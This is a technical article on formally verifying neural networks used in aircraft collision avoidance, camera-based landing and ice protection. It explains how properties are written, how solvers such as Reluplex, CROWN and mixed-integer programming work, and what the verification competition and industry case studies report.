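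Those errors may also be concentrated where they matter most, in the states that need a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. The tables have ten values of τ and the networks were built for nine, so the two may come from different versions of the design, which could explain some of the disagreement. If, for illustration, 95% of states were "clear of conflict", the first of the five networks would be about 96% accurate overall and still choose the wrong advisory in over 40% of the states that need a turn.

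Real encounters fall between the grid points, and Christensen and colleagues round each one to the nearest grid state. HorizontalCAS has 41 bearing values. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that moves the intruder nearly 800 feet sideways, more than the 500 feet that defines a near collision. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead, and a poor interpolation scheme can itself cause collisions, according to *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the software vendor MathWorks.

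A solver can check the inputs between grid points if X is a set of boxes with grid points at their corners. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and checked whether every advisory the network could give in each box was consistent with the table. The guarantee covers every point in a box, but the study fixed both speeds and set τ to zero to keep the number of boxes manageable.

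### Landing: bounded error and local stability

For the runway alignment network, the ideal property would limit the error in the estimated position:

for every image x that a camera could take from position p, |f(x) − p| ≤ E

E is the largest tolerable error, such as the 6 metres of sideways distance in the earlier invented example. A solver cannot check this property because no formula lists all the images that a camera could take from a given position. Engineers therefore start from one image, x<sub>0</sub>, whose true position p<sub>0</sub> they know, and let X contain the images that differ from it only slightly:

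if no pixel of x differs from x<sub>0</sub> by more than ε, then |f(x) − p<sub>0</sub>| ≤ E

Local stability is a similar property that does not use the true position. In the notation of Flinkow and colleagues, with x<sub>0</sub> as the starting image, it is:

if ‖x − x<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x<sub>0</sub>)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for a distance, commonly the largest change in any single number. The property requires that changing the input by up to ε changes the output by no more than δ. If the network is wrong by 2 metres on the original image and δ is 4 metres, its error cannot exceed 6 metres for any image within ε of the original. The network must also be accurate, because one that answered "on the centreline" for every image would be perfectly stable but wrong whenever the aircraft was off the centreline.

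The engineer also has to keep ε small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the region. One of the Boeing networks that Kouvaros and colleagues checked helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from eight numbers (the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle) and rejects the landing if the estimate is above 0.75. For 50 simulated collisions, the researchers required the estimate to stay at or above 0.75 in all nearby states. Failures rose from two to five as they enlarged the region. They suspect the network was right in some of these cases, because a large enough change of position or speed turns a collision into a safe pass.

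Both landing properties apply only near the chosen images. *Reluplex* also defines a global version, in which the solver runs two copies of the network and checks that any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce similar scores. This works for scores but not for advisories, since the advice has to change somewhere. *Reluplex* could prove the global version only for small networks. More recently, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* works through an example covering the entire operational design domain of an ACAS Xu network.

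### Physical surrogates: stability, monotonicity and bounded error

Airbus has written one of the most detailed stability properties for an aircraft surrogate. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, studied networks that turn 216 loads on an aircraft into 81 stresses in its structure. Each load may change by up to 5% of its value. Each stress f<sub>i</sub> must then stay within these limits:

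- if |f<sub>i</sub>(x)| ≤ 10, it may change by at most 1
- if |f<sub>i</sub>(x)| > 10, it may change by at most 5% of its value

Small stresses have a fixed limit because 5% of a stress near zero would allow almost no change. But the allowed change drops abruptly where the percentage limit takes over, so a stress of 10 may change by 1 while a stress of 11 may change by only 0.55. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) expresses the same property as a maximisation problem, which is to find the largest amount by which any output can exceed its limits. From the result, the engineer can also see how serious a violation is.

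About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed, although Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues considered the requirement permissive. The networks were research prototypes, but the property itself may also explain some of the failures. Suppose a stress equals one load minus another, 100 − 80 = 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. A surrogate that predicted the stress perfectly would fail this check, because the stress in the real structure changes by that much.

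Monotonicity avoids the need to choose a tolerance. A function is monotonic in an input if raising that input can only ever push the output in one direction. It is partially monotonic if this holds for some inputs and not necessarily for others. For a network that sets the heating of a wing, colder air should never lower the demanded heat:

if x′ has a lower temperature than x and is otherwise identical, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

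This condition compares two runs of the network, so the solver again needs two copies. Computer scientists call such comparisons hypersafety properties, and Urban illustrates them with braking distance in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. For continuous inputs, an engineer can write the same condition as a limit on the slope, ∂f/∂T ≤ 0, where T is the temperature. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) takes this approach for a chosen subset of inputs.

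A slope makes no sense for a yes-or-no input, such as whether a heater is working. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, therefore compare outputs directly and calculate upper and lower bounds on how much of the input space violates monotonicity. They think regulators may eventually make formal checks of monotonicity mandatory. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), requires networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components to be monotonic only around given points.

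The property also has to be physically true. Very cold clouds tend to hold less liquid water, so the heat a wing needs may fall as the air gets colder. The heating property makes sense only if water content is a separate input that stays fixed in the comparison.

Neither stability nor monotonicity shows that a surrogate is close to the simulation it replaces. Bounded error does. If g is the simulation, the property is:

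for every x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ E

g is usually a large physics program that the solver cannot analyse. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, avoids this problem for networks that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. An underestimate could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the main requirement is that f(x) be at least g(x). Because braking distance rises with speed, the simulated distance at any speed between 60 and 65 metres per second cannot exceed the simulated distance at 65. The solver therefore only has to check that the network's estimate never falls below that one number in the interval.

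Training a network to guarantee an overestimate raised the typical error against the reference from 3.3, for an ordinary network, to 445.7, about 135 times as large. Pilots would soon learn to ignore such a cautious warning.

### Turning the operational design domain into X

The region X should contain everything in the operational design domain and as little as possible outside it. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, describes the usual method at present, which is to find the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. The resulting region is a box, which is based on the assumption that the inputs vary independently, but aircraft measurements seldom do.

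The domain of *LARD 2.0*, with its descent paths of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, makes a convenient example. Suppose a network takes distance and height as its two inputs and recommends a rate of descent. Measuring both from the start of the runway for simplicity, the domain has four corners:

| Distance | Lowest height | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|
| 280 m | 9 m | 25 m |
| 6,000 m | 189 m | 546 m |

The box allows any distance from 280 to 6,000 metres with any height from 9 to 546 metres, so it includes an aircraft 280 metres from the runway and 546 metres up, which would have to dive at 63 degrees to reach the runway. If the network recommends a dangerous descent rate there, the solver will report a counterexample that could never occur on a normal approach. Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, points out that counterexamples outside the domain have no meaning for certification. Retraining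 the network to remove them also wastes effort.

Liu proposes using the convex hull of realistic points instead. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make stretched around the points. Here it is a narrow wedge between the four corners, with about 35% of the box's area, and it leaves out the impossible dive. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Those conditions are linear, so the best current solvers can handle them directly.

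A convex hull can still include unrealistic inputs and leave out real ones. If the real domain is curved or has two separate parts, the hull also covers the empty space inside the curve or between the parts. A hull built from recorded flights leaves out rare conditions that none of those flights met, and with hundreds of inputs, even an ordinary new measurement will often fall outside it. It makes sense to try the box first, because a property that holds for the whole box also holds for any hull inside it. The engineer needs the hull only if the box produces unrealistic counterexamples.

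An engineer can also use known rules to exclude parameter combinations. The collision avoidance standards cover aircraft at up to 600 knots but, as Christensen and colleagues report, give 400 knots as the highest expected closing speed for an intruder approaching from behind. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI* (2026) proposes filtering combinations with such constraints, as part of a method for meeting EASA's demand for complete coverage of the domain.

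### Technical differences between the functions

The common form carries over from one function to another, but these differences affect which properties an engineer can write:

| | Landing | Collision avoidance | Ice protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to one network | 128 pixels for runway alignment; 195,075 numbers for a Boeing camera network | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 in the published surrogates |
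| Exact reference answer | Only for images with a known camera position | Yes, at every grid state | No; simulations and measurements are approximate |
| Output | Continuous: distance, angle or position of runway corners | Discrete: one of 5 or 9 advisories, chosen by continuous scores | Discrete for detection; continuous for ice shape or heat |
| Memory of earlier outputs | None when the network treats each image separately | Yes; the previous advisory selects the network | Often none in the network, although ice and heat build up on the wing |
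| Physical response | Drift of about a metre per second for each degree of heading error after touchdown | Seconds, with a new advisory each second | Seconds to minutes |

Requiring a network to match a reference answer exactly is reasonable only where that answer exists and the output is discrete. The other functions need a tolerance, and someone has to justify it.

### Properties that hold but prove little

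Property 3 is less reassuring than it sounds. It requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is heading straight for the aircraft, but it applies only when the two are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would then meet in less than a second, in which even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways. An advisory that could prevent the collision would have to come much earlier, at distances the property does not cover.

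Property 3 also covers a tiny region, about one forty-millionth of the volume covered by Property 7, which spans the full range of all five inputs. It leaves out half of the head-on encounters because it requires ψ to be at least 3.10. Headings wrap around at 3.14 radians, so an intruder at −3.12 is as nearly head-on as one at 3.12, but only the second meets that condition. Property 4, about an intruder flying in the same direction, requires ψ to be exactly zero, so it excludes an intruder that is a hundredth of a degree off.

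The same problem affects images. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked a Boeing network that identifies objects in camera images, and proved it stable for all 20 test images with ε = 0.0001 and for six with ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so neither ε is large enough to include any 8-bit image other than the original.

The input region X can even be empty. The ACAS Xu networks measure angles in radians, up to 3.14. If an engineer thinking in degrees typed "ψ at least 178", no valid inputs would remain, and the solver would correctly report that it found no counterexample. Engineers can guard against this with a simple check, having the solver find any point in X before it checks the property.

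The bound in Property 1 is too loose to determine the advice. A score of 1,500 for "clear of conflict" satisfies it, but another advisory could have a lower score, and the aircraft would then turn to avoid an intruder more than 17 kilometres away. Properties can also be too weak in combination. A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy Properties 3 and 4 but would steer the aircraft straight into some intruders.

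The most serious gap is that none of the ten properties mentions a collision. Each concerns one decision, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that no one had proved that an aircraft using these networks would avoid a collision from every starting state. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues later added a closed-loop version of the benchmark for this purpose.

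An engineer can work backwards from a hazard to a property of a single decision. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the region where each advisory would be safe and approximated its edges with straight lines so that a solver could use them. They then checked whether the network ever gave an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands of cases where it did.

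## Checking the network by itself

A solver works with whole ranges of inputs because it cannot try every input in a region. It calculates limits on the output and, if they are too loose to settle the question, divides the problem into smaller cases. A network with two inputs shows how this works.

### A worked example

The network has two hidden units and one output:

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

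h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

Both inputs can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. The largest possible output is 2, so the property holds, but the solver has to prove it.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bounds. The sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies between −2 and 2, so h<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 2. The same range holds for h<sub>2</sub>, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because 4 is more than 2.5. For y to reach 4, both units would have to output 2, which requires x<sub>2</sub> to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Interval bounds still allow 4 because they treat the two units as if each had its own x<sub>2</sub>.

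Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. If z is the number that enters a ReLU, the graph of h = max(0, z) from −2 to 2 is a bent line, flat at first and then rising to 2. The solver replaces it with the triangle around it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z/2 + 1

The last inequality is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Using it for both units gives:

y ≤ (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 + (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 = x<sub>1</sub> + 2 ≤ 3

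This time x<sub>2</sub> cancels out, and the limit falls from 4 to 3. It is still too high because the triangle contains points that the real ReLU cannot produce. At x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, for instance, the triangle allows each unit to output 1.5, but each outputs 1. The network's output there is 2, so this input is not a counterexample.

To close the gap, the solver splits the problem on the state of a ReLU. A unit is active when z is at least 0, and then h = z. Otherwise it is inactive and h = 0. If h<sub>1</sub> is inactive, y equals h<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 2. If h<sub>1</sub> is active, the linear limit is still 3, so the solver splits that case again on h<sub>2</sub>. Then y is 2x<sub>1</sub> if both units are active and x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> if only h<sub>1</sub> is, and both values are at most 2.

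| Step | Upper limit on y | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Undecided |
| h<sub>1</sub> inactive | 2 | Yes |
| h<sub>1</sub> active | 3 | Undecided |
| Both active | 2 | Yes |
| h<sub>1</sub> active, h<sub>2</sub> inactive | 2 | Yes |

The solver needed three final cases instead of four because it never had to split the case with h<sub>1</sub> inactive on h<sub>2</sub>. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, with about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, so a solver can succeed only if such savings let it rule out nearly all of them in bulk.

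A smaller input region helps too. If x<sub>1</sub> ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x<sub>2</sub> from −0.5 to 0.5, both units are always active, so y is exactly 2x<sub>1</sub> and neither unit needs to be split into cases.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for a violation of the property. For the worked network, it searches for inputs between −1 and 1 that make y greater than 2.5. If it shows there are none, the property holds.

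Reluplex was the first solver of this type to handle networks the size of ACAS Xu's. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and one for its output, and the solver can temporarily give them values that don't match. Suppose it is searching the worked network for an output of at least 1.5. It might start with every variable at zero and raise h<sub>1</sub> to 1.5. The first ReLU's input is still zero, so the solver fixes the mismatch by setting x<sub>1</sub> to 1 and x<sub>2</sub> to 0.5. The second ReLU then has an input of 0.5 and an output of 0, so the solver raises h<sub>2</sub> to 0.5. Both ReLUs are now satisfied and y is 2, so the search has succeeded without any splits.

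Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, which can show that a unit is always active or always inactive. According to *Reluplex*, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver traces which split caused it. If the cause is the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

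General-purpose solvers did much worse. *Reluplex* reports testing several of them on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

No solver is likely to be fast on every network, though. *Reluplex* proves that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always efficient. The proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. For example, if three inputs are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub>)) is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. So a solver that could quickly check any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle.

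### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU this way, an engineer adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For a unit of the worked network, whose input lies between −2 and 2, the inequalities are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If a is 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. An optimiser such as Gurobi then checks whether the inequalities for the whole network and the opposite of the property can all be true at once. If it shows that they cannot, the property holds.

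Optimisers usually begin by letting a be a fraction, which makes the problem much easier. The largest h that the inequalities then allow is z/2 + 1, which is the top edge of the triangle. The optimiser therefore starts from the linear limit of 3 and improves on it by fixing each a at 0 or 1.

The 2s in the inequalities are the limits on z, so it helps to calculate tight limits first. With a loose range of −10 to 10 for each unit, the starting limit on y would be 11 instead of 3. The final answer would be the same, but in a large network the optimiser might have to check far more cases to reach it.

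### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful solvers today use bound propagation, which computes limits through the network layer by layer. CROWN, a widely used version, bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines, then substitutes these bounds from the output back to the input, as in the calculation that gave y ≤ x<sub>1</sub> + 2.

When a unit could be active or inactive, the lower line h ≥ αz holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the worked network, α = 0 gives the exact lower limit, y ≥ 0, whereas α = 1 gives only y ≥ 2x<sub>1</sub>, and 2x<sub>1</sub> can be as low as −2. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest limits.

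CROWN alone can prove a property, but it is incomplete, so it may fail to reach an answer. Branch and bound makes it complete. The solver bounds the whole problem, splits it if the bound is too loose, bounds each part, and drops every part that satisfies the property. The table for the worked network shows this procedure. A graphics processor can bound many parts at once.

A solver can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the input square in the worked example into quarters at x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0 gives linear limits of 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1, which is just enough to prove the property. Splitting the inputs suits networks that have few of them, such as those for collision avoidance. Splitting on ReLUs makes more sense for a network with thousands of input pixels.

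### The order in which to use them

An engineer can save a lot of time by starting with the fast methods. For the stress-prediction networks described earlier, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus first searched for a counterexample, then tried bounds that are quick to compute, and then used exact methods on the cases that were left.

The search is called an attack. In projected gradient descent, a common type, the program starts from an input in the region, calculates which small change would bring the output closest to a violation, makes that change and repeats. If a step would leave the region, the program moves the input back to the edge. Suppose the worked network's property were y ≤ 1.5, which is false. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the attack would increase x<sub>1</sub> until it reached 1, where y is 2. Starting from (−0.5, 0.1), the attack would stay where it started, because both units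 are inactive there and small changes don't affect the output. Attacks therefore usually run from many starting points.

Ducoffe and colleagues ran the attack separately on each of the network's 81 outputs, since a violation on any one of them fails the test point. Where the attack found no violation, they tried to prove the property with CROWN, and then with a mixed-integer program if CROWN could not settle the point. The attack had found every violation, so the slower methods were needed only for proofs.

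That will not always happen. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a set of 60 checks in which some networks have counterexamples deliberately hidden from this type of attack. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses only an attack and CROWN-style bounds, found none of them, while Vibecheck, a full solver, found 39. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

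Using only steps that take little compute, SuperSimple settled 92 of the competition's 186 checks on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with 54 proofs and 38 counterexamples. The other 94 needed an exact method.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

In 2017, Reluplex spent about ten days of computing time on the 166 checks of the ACAS Xu networks it completed, and it timed out on five more. In the 2026 competition, solvers had 116 seconds for each check. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, completed all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

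The competition numbers its checks without naming the property, but they appear to follow the original order. On that reading, the results compare as follows, with PyRAT's times leaving out a few seconds of start-up:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (45 networks) | 41 proved, in 2.7 hours on average; 4 timed out | 45 proved, each in under 3 seconds |
| 3 (42 networks) | All proved, in 11 minutes on average | All proved, each in under 4 seconds |
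| 5 (1 network) | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3 seconds |
| 6 (1 network) | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10 seconds |
| 7 (1 network) | Timed out | Violated; counterexample in 2 seconds |
| 8 (1 network) | Violated; counterexample in 11 hours | Violated; counterexample in 1 second |

Newer hardware explains part of the difference, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But the solver nnenum proved Property 6 in 36 seconds without one, so much of the improvement probably comes from better algorithms.

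When a check takes ten seconds instead of 50 hours, an engineer can repeat it after every round of training and try several versions of the requirement in an afternoon, rather than running it once at the end of a project.

Solvers can also handle aircraft networks with more inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that predict the remaining life of components from 400 to 800 measurements, and seven solvers completed all 62 checks on them. In general, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights and offsets, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most ReLUs in a fixed state. The same solver completed only 38 of 60 checks on much smaller image networks, where the checks were chosen to be hard.

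The time also depends heavily on the size of the region. *Reluplex* tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice of one ACAS Xu network. For one test point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

### Boeing's networks

Kouvaros and colleagues, from Boeing and Imperial College London, used one solver, Venus, on two very different networks. Venus turns the problem into a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi.

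The network that decides whether to reject a landing has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, about the same size as an ACAS Xu network. Its last step is a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Venus could not handle the sigmoid, so the researchers checked the sigmoid's input against about 1.10, the value that gives a probability of 0.75. Each check took Venus less than a second, partly because it covered only the neighbourhood of a single encounter.

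They also varied one input at a time to imitate the failure of a single sensor. Out of 50 simulated collisions, changing the intruder's speed could make the network miss three, and changing any other input could make it miss one. The speed measurement may therefore need the most protection, although three against one is a small difference and the network may again have been right in some of these cases.

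The other network identifies objects in camera images. It has roughly 100,000 units and takes 195,075 numbers as input. At first Venus ran out of memory or time just writing down the inequalities. The researchers had to improve it by using the fact that each unit in this type of network depends on only a small patch of the layer before. They then checked 20 images, allowing two hours for each:

| Largest change to any pixel | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
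|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20, in 42 minutes on average | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6, in 45 minutes on average | 2, in 81 minutes on average | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10, in 70 minutes on average | 10 |

On the pixel scale assumed earlier, only the last row allows a change of a full shade, and Venus proved nothing in that row. In one counterexample, the network no longer recognised a vehicle and reported it as an unknown object.

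A different solver, Marabou, produced the one proof and one counterexample for Boeing's collision-avoidance network described in the opening section. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and many of the same researchers developed it. The counterexample is at the edge of the permitted distances, so it doesn't show how far the failure extends. An engineer could find out by raising the minimum distance a little at a time and repeating the check until Marabou returned a proof.

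The network learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulator. It had no lookup table to match, so its developers had to define good behaviour before they could check anything. The proof covers only close intruders flying in the same direction, not those crossing from the side.

### Proving an error bound cell by cell

Properties that cover only particular encounters leave most of the input space unchecked. Aviation engineers also want evidence of generalisation, which Cofer describes as how a network responds to inputs inside the operational design domain but between its training points. This evidence is usually statistical, showing with a stated level of confidence that the error is below some limit.

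*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from Collins Aerospace that uses a proof instead of statistics. The method applies to networks that approximate a function with few inputs, each within known limits. The engineer divides the input space into cells and writes a property for each one, stating that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout the cell. A solver based on bounds then checks every cell. Where a proof fails, the engineer obtains more data, divides the cell into smaller ones and tries again. If every cell passes, the error bound holds across the whole input space. Clavière's team used the method on an avionics function.

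A proof of this sort also needs a limit on how fast the true function can change, because the data give its value only at certain points. Suppose a function is known to be 5 at the centre of a cell, its slope never exceeds 2, and the cell extends 0.1 to either side. The true value must lie between 4.8 and 5.2 throughout the cell. If the permitted error is 0.5, it is enough for the solver to prove that the network's output stays between 4.7 and 5.3.

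If that proof fails, the engineer can cut the cell in half and run the simulation again at each new centre. Each half extends only 0.05 from its centre, so the true value stays within 0.1 of the value there, and the network's output is now allowed to differ from that value by up to 0.4. The solver's bounds are also tighter on a smaller cell. Both changes make the proof easier, but the engineer has to run more simulations.

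The difficulty is the number of cells. With k divisions for each of d inputs, there are k<sup>d</sup> cells:

| Inputs | Cells with 10 divisions per input | Time at 0.01 seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 7 | 10 million | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3 years |

The runway alignment network takes 128 pixels as input, and even splitting each pixel's range in two would give about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> cells. Collins Aerospace reduces the number by using large cells where the proof is easy and small ones only where it fails, and MathWorks uses a similar adaptive mesh to check the stability of the ACAS Xu networks. This can make the method practical for the published ice-protection surrogates, which have five to seven inputs, but not for a camera network that needs 10<sup>38</sup> cells.

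### Proved, violated or timed out

#### Proved

A proof covers one set of weights, one region and one property. It also depends on the solver, which may have bugs. In a solver competition, Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a right answer and took away 150 for a wrong one. Over the 3,373 main checks, PyRAT and Vibecheck had no penalties, α,β-CROWN had one, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Some penalties were for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample.

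An engineer should also find out what a tool's "proved" result means. One competitor, SobolBox, reports "proved" when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a guarantee. All 115 of its "proved" results on ACAS Xu were correct, but it received two penalties on a set of image-generating networks.

Rounding is another weakness, since most solvers use ordinary computer arithmetic, which is fast but rounds its results. *Reluplex* acknowledges that its safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a correct result. It reports that Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, whereas the 2026 results, read in the same order as before, show that it failed on 34 and was proved on two. Rounding may be the reason, or the two teams may have written the property slightly differently. Running two solvers that share no code is sensible. Some researchers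 go further by building solvers that write out each proof, so that a much simpler program can check it.

#### Violated

A counterexample is easier to confirm, because the engineer can run the network on it. The competition's organisers do this with a fixed version of standard software. They put a counterexample in a separate category if it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because rounding on a different computer might change the result.

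The engineer then has to decide whether the violation matters, because the input may lie outside the operational design domain or the property may not apply to the network. The competition runs Property 3 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the three it was not written for, and all three appear among the 47 violations. By contrast, the counterexample to Property 8 showed a real defect. It confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

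#### Timed out

A timeout is not evidence that a network satisfies or violates a property. The network that timed out on Property 7 in 2017 turned out to violate it, while the four that timed out on Property 1 turned out to satisfy it. In a safety case, an engineer has to count a region that timed out as unproved, no matter how many nearby regions passed.

Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a longer time limit would let Venus certify the remaining images, because it is a complete verifier and must eventually reach an answer. But that answer could equally be a counterexample, and each additional ReLU that the solver has to split can double the work. Dividing the region into smaller pieces is often a better use of the time, because most of the pieces may pass quickly, which narrows down where the difficulty is.

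The structure of the network can also cause a timeout. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to check, by making more of its ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the region. A developer choosing between two equally accurate networks will usually find the one whose ReLUs mostly stay in one state quicker to verify.

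## Checking networks that read camera images for landing

A network that reads images from a landing camera takes thousands or millions of numbers as input, compared with a handful for a collision avoidance network. The extra inputs slow the solver, but deciding which images it should check is harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can model the range of real images mathematically.

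Some researchers prove properties only for small changes to particular images. Others replace the camera with a mathematical model, so a solver can work with the aircraft's position instead of pixels. Daedalean and Xwing, two companies that have built landing systems, relied on statistics from flights and simulations.

### From a corner error to a position error

In a simple camera model, a runway looks narrower in proportion to its distance:

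width in pixels = f × true width ÷ distance

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For the camera that Bougacha and colleagues simulated, f is about 887. From 2,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide spans 20 pixels. If a network places one of the two nearest corners a single pixel too far out, the runway seems to span 21 pixels, and the formula puts the aircraft about 95 metres too close. At other distances, the same one-pixel mistake has these effects:

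| True distance | Runway width in the image | Error in distance | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 10 pixels | 365 m | 2.3 m |
| 2,000 m | 20 pixels | 95 m | 1.1 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 24 m | 0.6 m |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 2 m | 0.2 m |

The error in distance grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a pixel tolerance that is safe near the runway may be far too loose further out. An error in distance also causes an error in estimated height. An aircraft 2,000 metres away on a 3-degree descent is about 105 metres up, and software that underestimates the distance by 95 metres will underestimate the height by about 5 metres.

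Real systems reduce these errors by using more of the image. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Daedalean developed and studied with the FAA. Its network estimates the point where the runway's two edges would meet if extended, three angles, and the distance in the image from that point to the near end of the runway. The designers chose not to rely on the runway's four corners alone because trees can hide them and a small error in locating a corner can cause a large error in height.

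The calculation also needs the runway's true width, which the system takes from a database. During one test approach, the database width was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated both distance and height. By the formula above, entering 43 metres for a 45-metre runway would make every calculated distance about 4% too short even with a perfect network, so a proof about the network cannot rule out this kind of error.

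### Proofs about key points

In 2023, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues from Imperial College London and Boeing checked a network that finds 16 known points on a runway, four at its corners and 12 on the painted markings. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* describes the network as a U-Net, a type that gives every pixel a score. It produces a separate map of scores for each key point, and the software picks the pixel with the highest score in each map. Ordinary geometry then converts the 16 points into the aircraft's position. The network has about two million adjustable numbers and reads greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels.

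The researchers extended the solver Venus to handle this design and checked a strict form of local stability, in which none of the 16 points may move by even one pixel. They allowed three types of change. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Noise can change each pixel by a different amount, up to a limit. They chose 20 images at random and gave Venus three hours for each check:

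| Type of change | Largest change | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
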